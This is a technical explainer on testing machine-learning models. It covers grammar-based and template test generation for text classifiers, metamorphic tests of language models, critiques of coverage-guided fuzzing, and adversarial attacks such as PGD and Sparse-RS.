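A fuzzer can add faint noise to a photograph without changing what it shows, but changing one letter of a word usually produces a non-word. None of the 200 strings made by replacing one letter of "elephant" is an English word. A tester learns little from a classifier's output on such text, because the text may no longer have a right label. (TensorFuzz could use random character changes because a banned word in its model's output was a failure whatever the input.) A tester can instead generate real sentences from a *grammar*, a set of rules for building sentences.

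### Deriving a sentence and changing one word

This is a cut-down version of an example grammar from Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Grammar Based Directed Testing of Machine Learning Systems*. A slash means "or":

- Sentence → NounPhrase Verb NounPhrase
- NounPhrase → John / Mary / Bob / Determiner Noun
- Verb → saw / ate
- Determiner → a / an / the / my
- Noun → dog / cat / cookie / park

The program starts with "Sentence" and keeps applying rules until only words are left. It might get "Mary Verb NounPhrase", then "Mary saw Determiner Noun", then "Mary saw my dog". It also saves the *derivation tree*, a record of which rule produced each word.

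To make a related input, the program picks a word, finds its rule and chooses another word that the rule allows. Replacing "Mary" gives "Bob saw my dog". For a network $N$ that sorts text by topic, the tester can then require

$$N(\text{Bob saw my dog})=N(\text{Mary saw my dog}).$$

The tester has to decide which rules are safe to use this way. The Verb rule also allows "Mary ate my dog", and a classifier could reasonably assign that sentence a different topic.

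Following the rules doesn't guarantee good English either. This small grammar produces 722 sentences, and 272 of them contain a mistake such as "an dog". Others, like "John ate the park", are grammatical but absurd.

### Ogma's search near a failure

Udeshi and Chattopadhyay's tool, Ogma, doesn't try to preserve meaning. Like DeepXplore, it uses disagreement between classifiers as its oracle, in this case two built for the same task. Each classifier returns a set of topics, so Ogma measures how much the sets $A$ and $B$ overlap with the Jaccard index:

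$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If each classifier returns five topics and they have one in common, the index is 1/9, or 0.11. If they have two in common, it is 2/8, or 0.25. A sentence counts as a failure when the index is below a threshold the tester sets, so a threshold of 0.15 would flag the first case but not the second.

The search needs no access to the network's internals and no seeds:

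1. Generate a random sentence from the grammar and run both classifiers on it.
2. Replace one randomly chosen word with another from the same rule.
3. If the new sentence fails, record it and continue from there.
4. If it passes but the previous sentence failed, go back to the previous one. If both passed, continue from the new one.

This works only if failures cluster. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay expect them to, because a well-trained network usually treats similar inputs alike, so inputs similar to a failing one are likely to fail too. They call two sentences similar if their derivation trees differ in exactly one word. Similarity therefore depends on how the grammar's rules are arranged. If "Frank" came from an extra rule for names, "Frank saw my dog" would not count as similar to "Mary saw my dog", although "Bob saw my dog" would.

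They tested three commercial classifiers, Rosette, Aylien and uClassify, which all use the same standard list of advertising topics. With six grammars and 2,000 steps per run, these were the average shares of generated sentences that failed:

| Classifiers compared | Ogma | Ogma without going back | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosette and Aylien | 90% | 58% | 71% |
| uClassify and Aylien | 88% | 51% | 73% |
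| Rosette and uClassify | 68% | 38% | 44% |

Ogma's failure rate was about 34% higher on average than random generation's. Without step 4's return to the last failure, Ogma did worse than random generation, so the gain depends on that step. The improvement of up to 489% reported in the abstract comes from one grammar and a very strict threshold of 0.05, where 41 of Ogma's 172 sentences failed, compared with 8 of 198 random ones. At a threshold of 0.45, random generation did slightly better than Ogma.

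I find the random column more informative than Ogma's lead. Two products that disagree on 44 to 73% of random sentences are probably a poor match for this kind of text. The developers confirmed the errors and said their classifiers lacked training on such sentences. The right advertising topic for "the monkey shot Bob" isn't obvious, and uClassify filed it mainly under hobbies and interests. Many of Ogma's failures are also close variants of earlier ones, as were many of the violations Zhang and Sui counted.

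Udeshi and Chattopadhyay also used the failures for retraining. They had no access to the commercial models, so they trained two small classifiers to tell which of two toy grammars a sentence came from. Adding failing sentences equal to 15% of the training set cut disagreements from 553 to 293 per 1,000 tests. But they used one classifier's labels for those sentences to train the other, which would make the two agree more often even if the labels were wrong.

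### Astraea's fairness tests

A metamorphic relation removes the need for a second classifier. Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, in *ASTRAEA*, combine one with a grammar to test fairness. The tester marks a rule as sensitive, such as the one for occupations, and the tool generates sentences that differ only in the word from that rule. For a model with numerical output $f$, the property is

$$|f(a)-f(a')|\le\tau,$$

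where $a$ and $a'$ are the two sentences and $\tau$ is the tolerance. In January 2021, Google's sentiment service scored "The CEO feels enraged" at −0.7, which is negative, and "The cleaner feels enraged" at 0.6, which is positive.

Astraea first chooses words at random and records how often tests with each word fail. It then picks words with higher failure rates more often. If 40 of 100 tests with "CEO" fail and 10 of 100 tests with "baker" fail, the tool will pick "CEO" four times as often.

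The same counts help a developer find the cause. For each word's failure rate $r_i$, Astraea calculates

$$\text{index}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{median}(r)}{\operatorname{median}_j\,|r_j-\operatorname{median}(r)|}$$

and flags the word if the index is above 2 or below −2. Suppose five occupations fail 10, 12, 14, 16 and 30% of the time. The median is 14, the median distance from it is 2, and the last occupation gets an index of 8. In NeuralCoref, a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, "CEO" had a failure rate of 98% and an index of 6.5, because the program linked "CEO" to "he" but not to "she".

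The threshold is looser than Soremekun and colleagues claim. They say that a word beyond 2 has more than a 95% chance of being an outlier if the rates follow a normal distribution, but with the formula as printed, about 18% of ordinary words would fall beyond it. Statisticians usually multiply the denominator by 1.48, which cuts this to about 5%, and "CEO" would still be beyond the threshold.

Astraea generated more than 573,000 test cases across 18 language-processing systems and found over 102,000 violations, a rate of about 18%. Favouring suspicious words raised the violation rate by a factor of 1.6. Retraining a sentiment model on new sentences containing the worst words cut its violations by 76% on average. Retraining also improved fairness by 45% on Winogender, a separate set of sentences that don't follow the grammar, so the model had learned more than the templates.

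Whether a difference is unfair depends on the developer's policy. BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, filled a blank with "his" 70% of the time for a doctor and 18% for a nurse. A developer might want equal figures, or figures that match the actual workforce, and Astraea lets them choose.

### CheckList's templates

The simplest kind of grammar is a template, a fixed sentence with blanks and a list of words for each blank. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool built around templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Three negations, four verbs and five things give 60 sentences, all of which should be negative. A language model can suggest words for the blanks, and the tester keeps the suitable ones.

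CheckList asks the tester to list the abilities that a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and to try three kinds of test on each:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple sentences with known labels.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another.
- A *directional test* makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

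The last two are metamorphic relations and work on unlabelled text. In the sentiment experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. They tested three commercial services in November 2019, along with BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
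|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Functionality: "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

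An ordinary accuracy test would have missed much of this. BERT classified 91.5% of movie-review sentences containing a negation correctly. But the table doesn't show how often the services failed in normal use, because each functionality test repeats one construction many times.

In a user study, 18 people spent two hours testing whether BERT could tell when two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs. Those with CheckList's list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198, but most of the improvement came from telling people what to test. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance.

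### Grammars and mutation compared

A grammar can produce inputs that are absent from the seeds. If no seed mentions a female farmer, a grammar with one rule for occupations and another for pronouns will still produce sentences about one. It also lets a tester work without confidential training data, such as medical records. But a grammar produces only what its author wrote rules for, so it will miss faults triggered only by sarcasm or a three-paragraph complaint if no rule covers them.

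Mutation starts from text that people wrote, with its odd phrasing and context, but a mutation can break the grammar or reverse the meaning. It also needs existing sentences as seeds. Soremekun and colleagues say that MT-NLP, a mutation-based fairness testing tool, needs tens of thousands of seeds, whereas a student wrote their first grammar in 30 to 45 minutes. In their own comparison, their grammar-based tool, Astraea, was 26 times as effective as MT-NLP at generating failing inputs, but only 1.03 times as effective as CheckList.

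*Astraea* also checked whether its generated sentences made sense. Grammarly accepted 97.4% of them, and 205 human judges rated them 81% as meaningful as human-written sentences. *GenFair* (2025) criticises Astraea's grammar for not reflecting real-world language, and CheckList for relying on handwritten templates that may miss subtle biases.

Testers can combine the two approaches. For example, CheckList's invariance tests put words from its lists into real tweets. Testers can also learn from the seeds how often to use each rule, as *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) does for ordinary programs. If 80% of the determiners in the seeds are "my", the generator picks "my" 80% of the time, but it can put "my" before a noun that never followed it in the seeds. The tool then selects the inputs that best serve the tester's goal and learns new probabilities from them.

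### Metamorphic tests of language models

Large language models make the oracle problem harder because they write free text and may answer the same question differently each time. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes metamorphic tests for hallucination, fairness, dialogue and autonomous agents, among other uses. It also covers using language models to propose metamorphic relations and write the tests.

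*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 relations from earlier research. One of the simplest is that paraphrasing the input shouldn't change the answer. The researchers implemented 36 of the relations in a tool and ran 561,297 groups of tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the tool as open-source and easy to extend. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), from the same research group, reports an average failure rate of 18%, and up to 80% for individual relations.

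These models are now well behind the best available, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The rates also include false alarms, which are a major challenge according to the 2025 study. If a paraphrase changes the meaning in 5% of tests and the model correctly changes its answer each time, 5 of the 18 percentage points are not faults. A model that sometimes changes its answer to an identical prompt will add more false alarms, so a tester should also measure how often that happens.

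A genuine violation is also hard to repair. A failing test of an ordinary program leads a developer to a piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* points out that a developer can add a filter or reword the prompt, but the cause may lie in billions of parameters and in training data the developer has never seen.

### Coverage in transformers

Guo and colleagues note that coverage-guided testing assumes that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes errors easier to find. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the transformers BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used seven criteria, including neuron, multisection and boundary coverage. They treated the outputs of each attention module and the inner and final values of each feed-forward module as neurons.

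Ren and colleagues left out the sign-sign coverage criterion because it compares pairs of inputs, and 10,000 tests make about 50 million pairs. They kept NeuraL Coverage, which needs a covariance matrix with about 17 million entries for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

One study added noise to texts and compared the results that fooled the model with those that didn't. The ones that fooled it added only 0.32% more coverage, so most of the new coverage came from the text being new, whether or not the model got it wrong. Coverage was better at measuring variety, reflecting how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of the 33 combinations tested and how evenly they represented the classes in 30.

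Using coverage to guide test generation slightly increased the number of adversarial inputs produced, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. Ren and colleagues conclude that a tester should weigh such gains against the computation needed to measure coverage on a large model. Outside testers can't measure coverage on many commercial models because they can't read the activations.

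## Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

Coverage-guided fuzzing assumes that inputs that put a network into a new internal state are more likely to expose faults. This makes sense for ordinary programs, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs. But every input to a network passes through every layer, and a combination of familiar activations can still produce a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues still listed the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem in 2025.

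The assumption combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- *Test sets with higher coverage reveal more failures.* Researchers can check this by measuring coverage and failures on many test sets.
- *Coverage guidance finds more failures than plain mutation.* This needs a comparison with a fuzzer that makes the same mutations but ignores coverage.
- *Retraining on the failures makes the network more robust.* This needs test inputs unrelated to the ones used for retraining.

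Most studies have found little link between coverage and failures. Few have compared coverage-guided with unguided fuzzing, and the reported gains from retraining are large but hard to interpret.

### Coverage and failures in 2,095 test sets

Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage by showing that it distinguishes test sets better than line coverage does. Line coverage was easy to beat, since ten inputs were enough to run every line, and the comparison doesn't show that extra neuron coverage exposes faults. On one task, the ordinary test set of PDF files already reached 100% neuron coverage, so new inputs couldn't increase it.

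Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link to failures directly. They started with two gradient attacks, Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error while staying within a distance limit. To each attack they added a term that spreads activity over more neurons. The Carlini-Wagner version looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

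$$\alpha L(x+\delta)+\|\delta\|_\infty+\lambda\sum_l D\big(a_l(x+\delta),U\big).$$

The first term falls as the attack gets closer to fooling the network, and the second keeps the change small. In the third, $D$ measures how far the activations $a_l$ of layer $l$ are from $U$, which represents equal activity across the layer's neurons. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues raised $\lambda$ in steps to 100,000.

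Harel-Canada and colleagues produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks that classified digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. For each set they measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and the share of images that fooled the network. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 possible correlations. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and both came from the same network and attack at neighbouring thresholds. Thirty-three were negative. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% with $\lambda=0$ to 53% with $\lambda=1$ and 35% with $\lambda=100{,}000$.

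This is good evidence that high neuron coverage doesn't indicate a test set full of failures. It is weaker evidence that coverage makes failures harder to find, because the added term competes with the attack's goal. A term that favoured brighter images might also have lowered the success rate. The added term also doesn't always raise coverage: on the two steering networks, coverage at the highest threshold fell by an average of 16% and 1%. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and say they don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

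### Less natural images, and sometimes less variety

The same experiments measured how natural the images looked, using two automatic scores for the photographs and driving scenes. The Inception score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the set includes many classes. The Fréchet Inception distance compares features that an image network extracts from the altered and original images, so a larger distance means the altered images look less natural.

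Of 64 correlations, 44 linked higher coverage with less natural images, and only one strongly linked it with more natural ones. In one pair of test sets, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while the Fréchet distance rose from 0.10 to 2.96. However, in 8 of the 32 correlations in Harel-Canada and colleagues' table, the distance tended to fall as coverage rose, though none of these correlations was stronger than −0.31. Their claim that raising coverage "invariably" increases the distance is therefore too strong.

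They also measured whether the network's answers were spread evenly over the classes. If $p_k$ is the share of images that the network puts in class $k$, the score for ten classes is

$$-\frac{\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln 10},$$

which is 1 when every class is equally common and 0 when the network always gives the same answer. In one experiment they took 300 correctly classified digits, 30 of each kind, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then answered "8" for 45% of them. Images of an 8 tend to activate the most neurons and images of a 6 the fewest, so making other digits resemble an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

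The reported score of 0.26 for this set can't be right, because the score would have been 0.30 even if all the other answers had been a single class. The answers were still clearly skewed. But the paper's own table gives little support to its general claim that higher coverage makes predictions more biased, since 39 of the 64 correlations link higher coverage with more even answers and about 21 with less even ones. The evidence that higher coverage reduces naturalness is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces variety.

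Other studies found a weak link between coverage and quality, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports that testers can still find unusual failures after neuron coverage reaches 100%.

### A better criterion and its critics

A better criterion than neuron coverage might track failures more closely. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that the neurons in a layer work together, so counting them one at a time misses most of what the layer does. They list eight requirements for a criterion, including that it should use the neurons' exact values, reflect how they vary together, be quick to update and leave the tester no settings to choose.

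Their own criterion, NeuraL Coverage, starts from each layer's covariance matrix $C$. For a layer of $m$ neurons, the score is the average size of the matrix's entries,

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}|C_{ij}|,$$

and the network's score is the sum over all layers. Yuan and colleagues tested it on nine networks for images and text. They report that the score rises with a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal errors, and that a fuzzer guided by it finds more errors, of more kinds, with more natural inputs.

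Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this is not a proper coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower the score, as it did in the earlier four-neuron example. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped to introduce surprise coverage, a rival criterion.

Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Suppose four tests make a neuron output 10, −10, 5 and −5. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the neuron's variance is 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, only those two count and the variance is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. If the scores of two ImageNet test sets differ by less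 than that, a tester can't tell whether the difference comes from the images or their order.

Another problem with adding up the layers is that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network that Kim and colleagues examined, so the score reflects very little of the other layers.

They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead of the sum of its entries. The determinant reflects the volume that the outputs fill, and it can distinguish patterns of correlation that have the same sum. They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and doesn't solve the other problems. They don't mention that a single neuron whose output never changes makes the determinant zero, whatever the rest of the layer does. In the four-neuron example, neuron 4 always outputs 0, so the layer would score zero.

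Kim and colleagues also question the evidence that NeuraL Coverage measures the quality of a test set. Yuan and colleagues decided beforehand which test sets were better, then checked whether each criterion ranked them in that order. For example, they assumed that the 10,000 ordinary CIFAR10 test images should score higher than 1,000 images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answers the same.

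To test this assumption, Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a network, imitating mistakes that developers make, and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the adversarially changed ones 46. This difference is too small to support the assumed ranking of changed images above ordinary ones, though Kim and colleagues seem to have changed the whole test set instead of 1,000 images.

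They call the fuzzing experiments properly designed and don't dispute them, so their review doesn't undermine the claim that NeuraL Coverage guides a fuzzer better than older criteria.

### Guided against unguided fuzzing

Comparing coverage criteria with one another doesn't show whether a fuzzer needs one at all. The best evidence that it does is the DeepHunter experiment on LeNet-4, where Xie and colleagues found about five times as many errors with neuron coverage and evenly chosen seeds as without coverage guidance. In other experiments, the effect of coverage guidance was small, as on transformers, or negative, as in DeepXplore. Even the gain on LeNet-4 may come mostly from letting changes to an input build up, which may also explain TensorFuzz's lead over random search.

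*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) concludes that the failures credited to high coverage were more likely due to a deliberate search for adversarial examples. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible activations into many small regions. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples turned up throughout these regions, while natural images were very sparse. A tool searching for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere.

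### How invalid images inflate the count

An image that no longer shows its original class usually keeps its seed's label in the test set. The fuzzer then counts almost any answer as a failure, even though no answer would be right. In an extreme case, Harel-Canada and colleagues ran DeepXplore and DeepTest and found that many of the generated driving scenes were completely white but still had their original steering angles.

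Coverage guidance can worsen the problem of counting unreadable images as failures, because a ruined image often produces unusual activations. Suppose an unguided fuzzer reports 1,000 failures, of which 5% are unreadable images, and a guided one reports 1,300, of which 30% are unreadable. The guided fuzzer reports 30% more failures but finds fewer real ones, 910 compared with 950.

Distance limits such as DeepHunter's reduce the problem but don't remove it. Vekariya and colleagues dropped such limits in *FuzzInsight* because they would also rule out realistic changes that affect a whole image, such as fog or poor light. They relied instead on using realistic changes, including rain, motion blur and altered contrast. But the fuzzer can apply several changes in a row, and under surprise coverage it keeps a mutant only if it is more surprising than its parent. This favours images increasingly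 unlike the training data, and the fuzzer doesn't check whether a person could still recognise them.

The paper's published data include a validity assessment, but the paper doesn't report the share of images that people or automatic checkers rejected. It reports more than 1.5 million failures. If 10% of the images that caused them were unrecognisable, more than 150,000 of those failures would be false.

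### FuzzInsight's 84 setups

*FuzzInsight* is the broadest comparison of fuzzer settings covered here. Vekariya and colleagues tested every combination of seven coverage criteria and three ways of choosing seeds on four image sets, for a total of 84 setups. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Each run started with every test image that the network classified correctly and lasted up to 15,000 iterations.

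They first measured seed use, the share of these starting images that led to at least one failure. Seed use averaged 6.99% with TensorFuzz's strategy, which in their version picks from the five newest seeds and one random seed. It was 64.61% with DeepHunter's strategy and 77.58% with their own method, *equalised sampling*, which limits how often the fuzzer may mutate the descendants of any one starting image.

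The limit was 100 mutations per starting image. If each iteration mutates one seed, 150 starting images would be enough for a full run within that limit, so the limit alone can't explain why the fuzzer used thousands. Setting the limit anywhere from 50 to 250 also made a difference of only about one percentage point. Most of the benefit probably comes from the order in which the fuzzer works through its queue.

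The number of iterations also limits seed use. A starting image counts as used only if it leads to a failure, however often the fuzzer mutates it. On SVHN, the fuzzer had 24,166 starting images and 15,000 iterations, so at one seed per iteration no method could have used more than 62% of the images. DeepHunter's strategy used 48.10% and equalised sampling used 48.82%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of the SVHN images failed to trigger new coverage, but a longer run might have raised both figures.

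### What each criterion costs to run

The criteria differed enormously in running time. These are the averages over the four image sets, all on the same computer:

| Criterion | Average time per run |
|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 128 minutes |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood form | 148 minutes |
| Surprise coverage, Mahalanobis form | 152 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | about 18.6 hours |
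| k-multisection coverage | 2 days 4.5 hours |

The first three criteria use only the network's final layer, which has one output per class, so a larger network adds little work. Latent space class dispersion took 112 minutes on a small digit classifier and 126 minutes on the much larger CIFAR-100 network. Multisection coverage checks 1,500 sections for every neuron, and its CIFAR-100 run took six and a half days.

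Some of this gap may come from the software. Yuan and colleagues found that most published code for coverage criteria processes values in slow loops, and that fuzzers using it spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made the code more than 100 times faster. Better code might change the ranking of the criteria, although Vekariya and colleagues argue that better hardware would not.

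### Does the choice of criterion matter?

Vekariya and colleagues also measured the failing images' coverage under every criterion, not just the one guiding the fuzzer. The results were similar whichever criterion guided it, and coverage under a given criterion was often higher when a different one did. On CIFAR-100, multisection coverage reached 75.83% when it guided the fuzzer and 79.83% when latent space class dispersion did. They take these results as a sign that a criterion requiring little computation can explore as much of the network as one requiring more.

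However, these figures may reflect the order in which the sets of images were measured. On SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, all four measures based on individual neurons rise with each step down the table's list of guiding criteria, from neuron coverage at the top to latent space class dispersion at the bottom. The only exception is the Mahalanobis form of surprise coverage. This pattern would appear if the software kept its record of covered neurons from one set of images to the next and the Mahalanobis runs were measured separately. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, and other explanations are possible. If it did happen, latent space class dispersion scored highest mainly because it was measured last.

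None of the 84 setups ran without a coverage criterion, so the experiment compares seven kinds of guidance but can't show that any of them beats plain mutation. The similar results could mean that all seven criteria guide the fuzzer equally well, or that the results depend almost entirely on the mutations and seed choice. An unguided run would have taken the least computation of any in the study and would have distinguished these explanations.

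### Retraining on the failures

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared retraining on coverage-guided tests with existing adversarial training. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they retrained models on images from DeepHunter and found that higher coverage didn't bring a matching rise in model quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* likewise concludes that improving coverage doesn't help make a network more robust.

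The gains in *FuzzInsight* look far more impressive. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on failures found under one criterion and tested it on failures found under the others. Average accuracy on these held-out failures rose from 2.82% to 80.36%, a gain of 77.53 percentage points. The gain ranged from 61.51 points on SVHN to 86.78 on MNIST, and the choice of criterion made little difference. Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points on average. (The paper gives the largest fall as 2.35 points in one place and 3.1 in another.)

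Seed choice mattered much more. These are the results for CIFAR-100, where the differences were largest. Some of the figures for DeepHunter and TensorFuzz follow from the differences or averages in the paper:

| Seed choice | Starting images used | Gain on held-out failures | Change on original test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised sampling | 99.4% | +84.05 points | +3.42 points |
| DeepHunter | about 82% | +77.40 points | not stated |
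| TensorFuzz | 10.3% | +23.95 points | −42.77 points |

Retraining on failures found with TensorFuzz's method of choosing seeds lowered accuracy on the original test images by an average of 21.05 points across all four image sets. The headline loss of 0.37 points therefore can't be an average over all 84 setups.

The gains show that a network can learn to handle the fuzzer's mutations, and that training on failures found under one criterion helps it handle those found under another. For three reasons, they don't show how much more robust the network has become in general.

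The held-out images were chosen because the old network got them wrong, so its accuracy on them had to start near zero, and almost any change to the network would have improved it. Training the same network again from a different random starting point, without any fuzzed images, might also fix many of these failures. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from retraining on the fuzzed images.

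The held-out images also contain the same kinds of change as the training images, such as fog, blur and altered contrast. A network that has learned to handle the fuzzer's simulated fog may still fail on real fog, or on a change the fuzzer never makes.

Finally, the two groups of images come from the same originals, because every run started from the same test images and, on CIFAR-100, equalised sampling used nearly all of them. The network could therefore train on a blurred copy of a photograph and then be tested on a foggy copy of it. It might recognise the photograph without having learned much about fog.

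The small loss on the original test images is hard to interpret for the same reason. The network was retrained on altered copies of many of these images, with the correct labels, although Vekariya and colleagues call the set an independent benchmark. Training on the copies helps the network keep classifying the originals correctly, so the loss on new images could be larger.

The old network had classified all the original images correctly, so memorising them can't fully explain the gain of 3.42 points on CIFAR-100. Any improvement must come from other test images. But retraining usually corrects some answers and makes others wrong. Here, training on altered copies of the originals protected answers that were already right, which would make the net change look better than it would on new photographs.

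Two explanations fit the seed-choice results equally well. Using more starting images makes the retraining data more varied, but it also adds mutated copies of more test images to that data. Researchers could separate these effects by splitting the test images before fuzzing, retraining on mutated copies of one half and testing the network only on the other.

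## How do these methods compare with standard adversarial attacks?

To find out whether a network fails near a particular image, a tester can run an adversarial attack, which searches for that failure directly. In published tests, attacks do much better than fuzzing on large inputs, provided the search can measure how close an input is to failing. Coverage-guided fuzzing has done well on networks with only a few inputs, and it can look for failures even when no such measure exists.

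### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs white-box access. It uses the network's loss $L(x,y)$, the number that training tries to reduce, which rises as the network loses confidence in the right class $y$. The tester chooses a limit $\epsilon$ on the $L_\infty$ distance and a step size $\alpha$. The attack then works like this:

1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the image.
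2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has moved too far back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the network still gives the right answer, start again from another random point.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update formula, in which $\Pi$ stands for pulling pixels back to the limit:

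$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.50, the limit is 0.3 and the step is 0.01. The random start moves the pixel to 0.62. If brightening it keeps raising the loss, it reaches 0.80 after 18 steps and stays there. All the other pixels move at the same time, each in its own direction.

Two older attacks are simpler versions of PGD. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps without a random start.

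Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They acknowledge that a point with much higher loss could still exist where gradients don't lead.

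A single run can miss a lot, though. One FGSM step cut the accuracy of an ordinary digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%, so almost any gradient attack looks good on such a network. Mądry and colleagues also trained a classifier on PGD's own adversarial examples, which made it much harder to fool. With a limit of 0.3, they got these results:

| Steps | Random starts | Most gradient calculations per image | Accuracy under attack |
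|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Without an attack, this classifier was right on 98.8% of images. The weakest run therefore caused errors on another 5.6% of images and the strongest on another 9.5%, so the weakest missed at least two fifths of the failures that attacks could cause. Most networks in the game and fuzzer experiments had no adversarial training, so high success rates against them are less impressive than they look.

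### Sparse-RS

PGD spreads small changes over the whole image, whereas the game changes a few pixels a lot. A closer rival to the game is the random search that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, designed for changing a fixed number of pixels. It needs the network's score for each class but no gradients, and it tries to reduce the margin between the right class and its best rival until it turns negative. The tester sets the number of pixels $k$, and the search goes as follows:

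1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and set each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Return some of these pixels to their original colours, and choose the same number of new pixels with new random colours.
3. Run the network. Keep the new version if its margin is smaller, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

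The search replaces fewer pixels at a time as it goes on. With $k=50$, it might replace ten at first and one at the end.

Croce and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs of 50,176 pixels each, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the share of images that two networks, VGG and ResNet, misclassified after an attack on 50 pixels, including any that they got wrong beforehand:

| Attack | Uses gradients? | VGG | ResNet |
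|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | no | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD adapted to count pixels | yes | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| The same, with gradients estimated from queries | no | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| A variant of JSMA | yes | 42.6% | 39.6% |

PGD missed a failure on at least 11% of the VGG images, although it had more access to the network than random search did. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but these attacks push pixels to their extremes and must also choose which pixels to change. Random search has a smaller advantage when the limit is 50 single colour values instead of 50 pixels. With that limit, Sparse-RS fooled VGG on 92.8% of images, and the best gradient attack fooled it on 89.6%.

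With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG on every image that VGG had classified correctly. The attack used a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

It can get by with so few queries because it doesn't need the best pixels, only good enough ones. Croce and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier with $d$ inputs that are each 0 or 1. The expected number of queries needed to find $k$ inputs from among the $m$ most useful is less than

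$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}.$$

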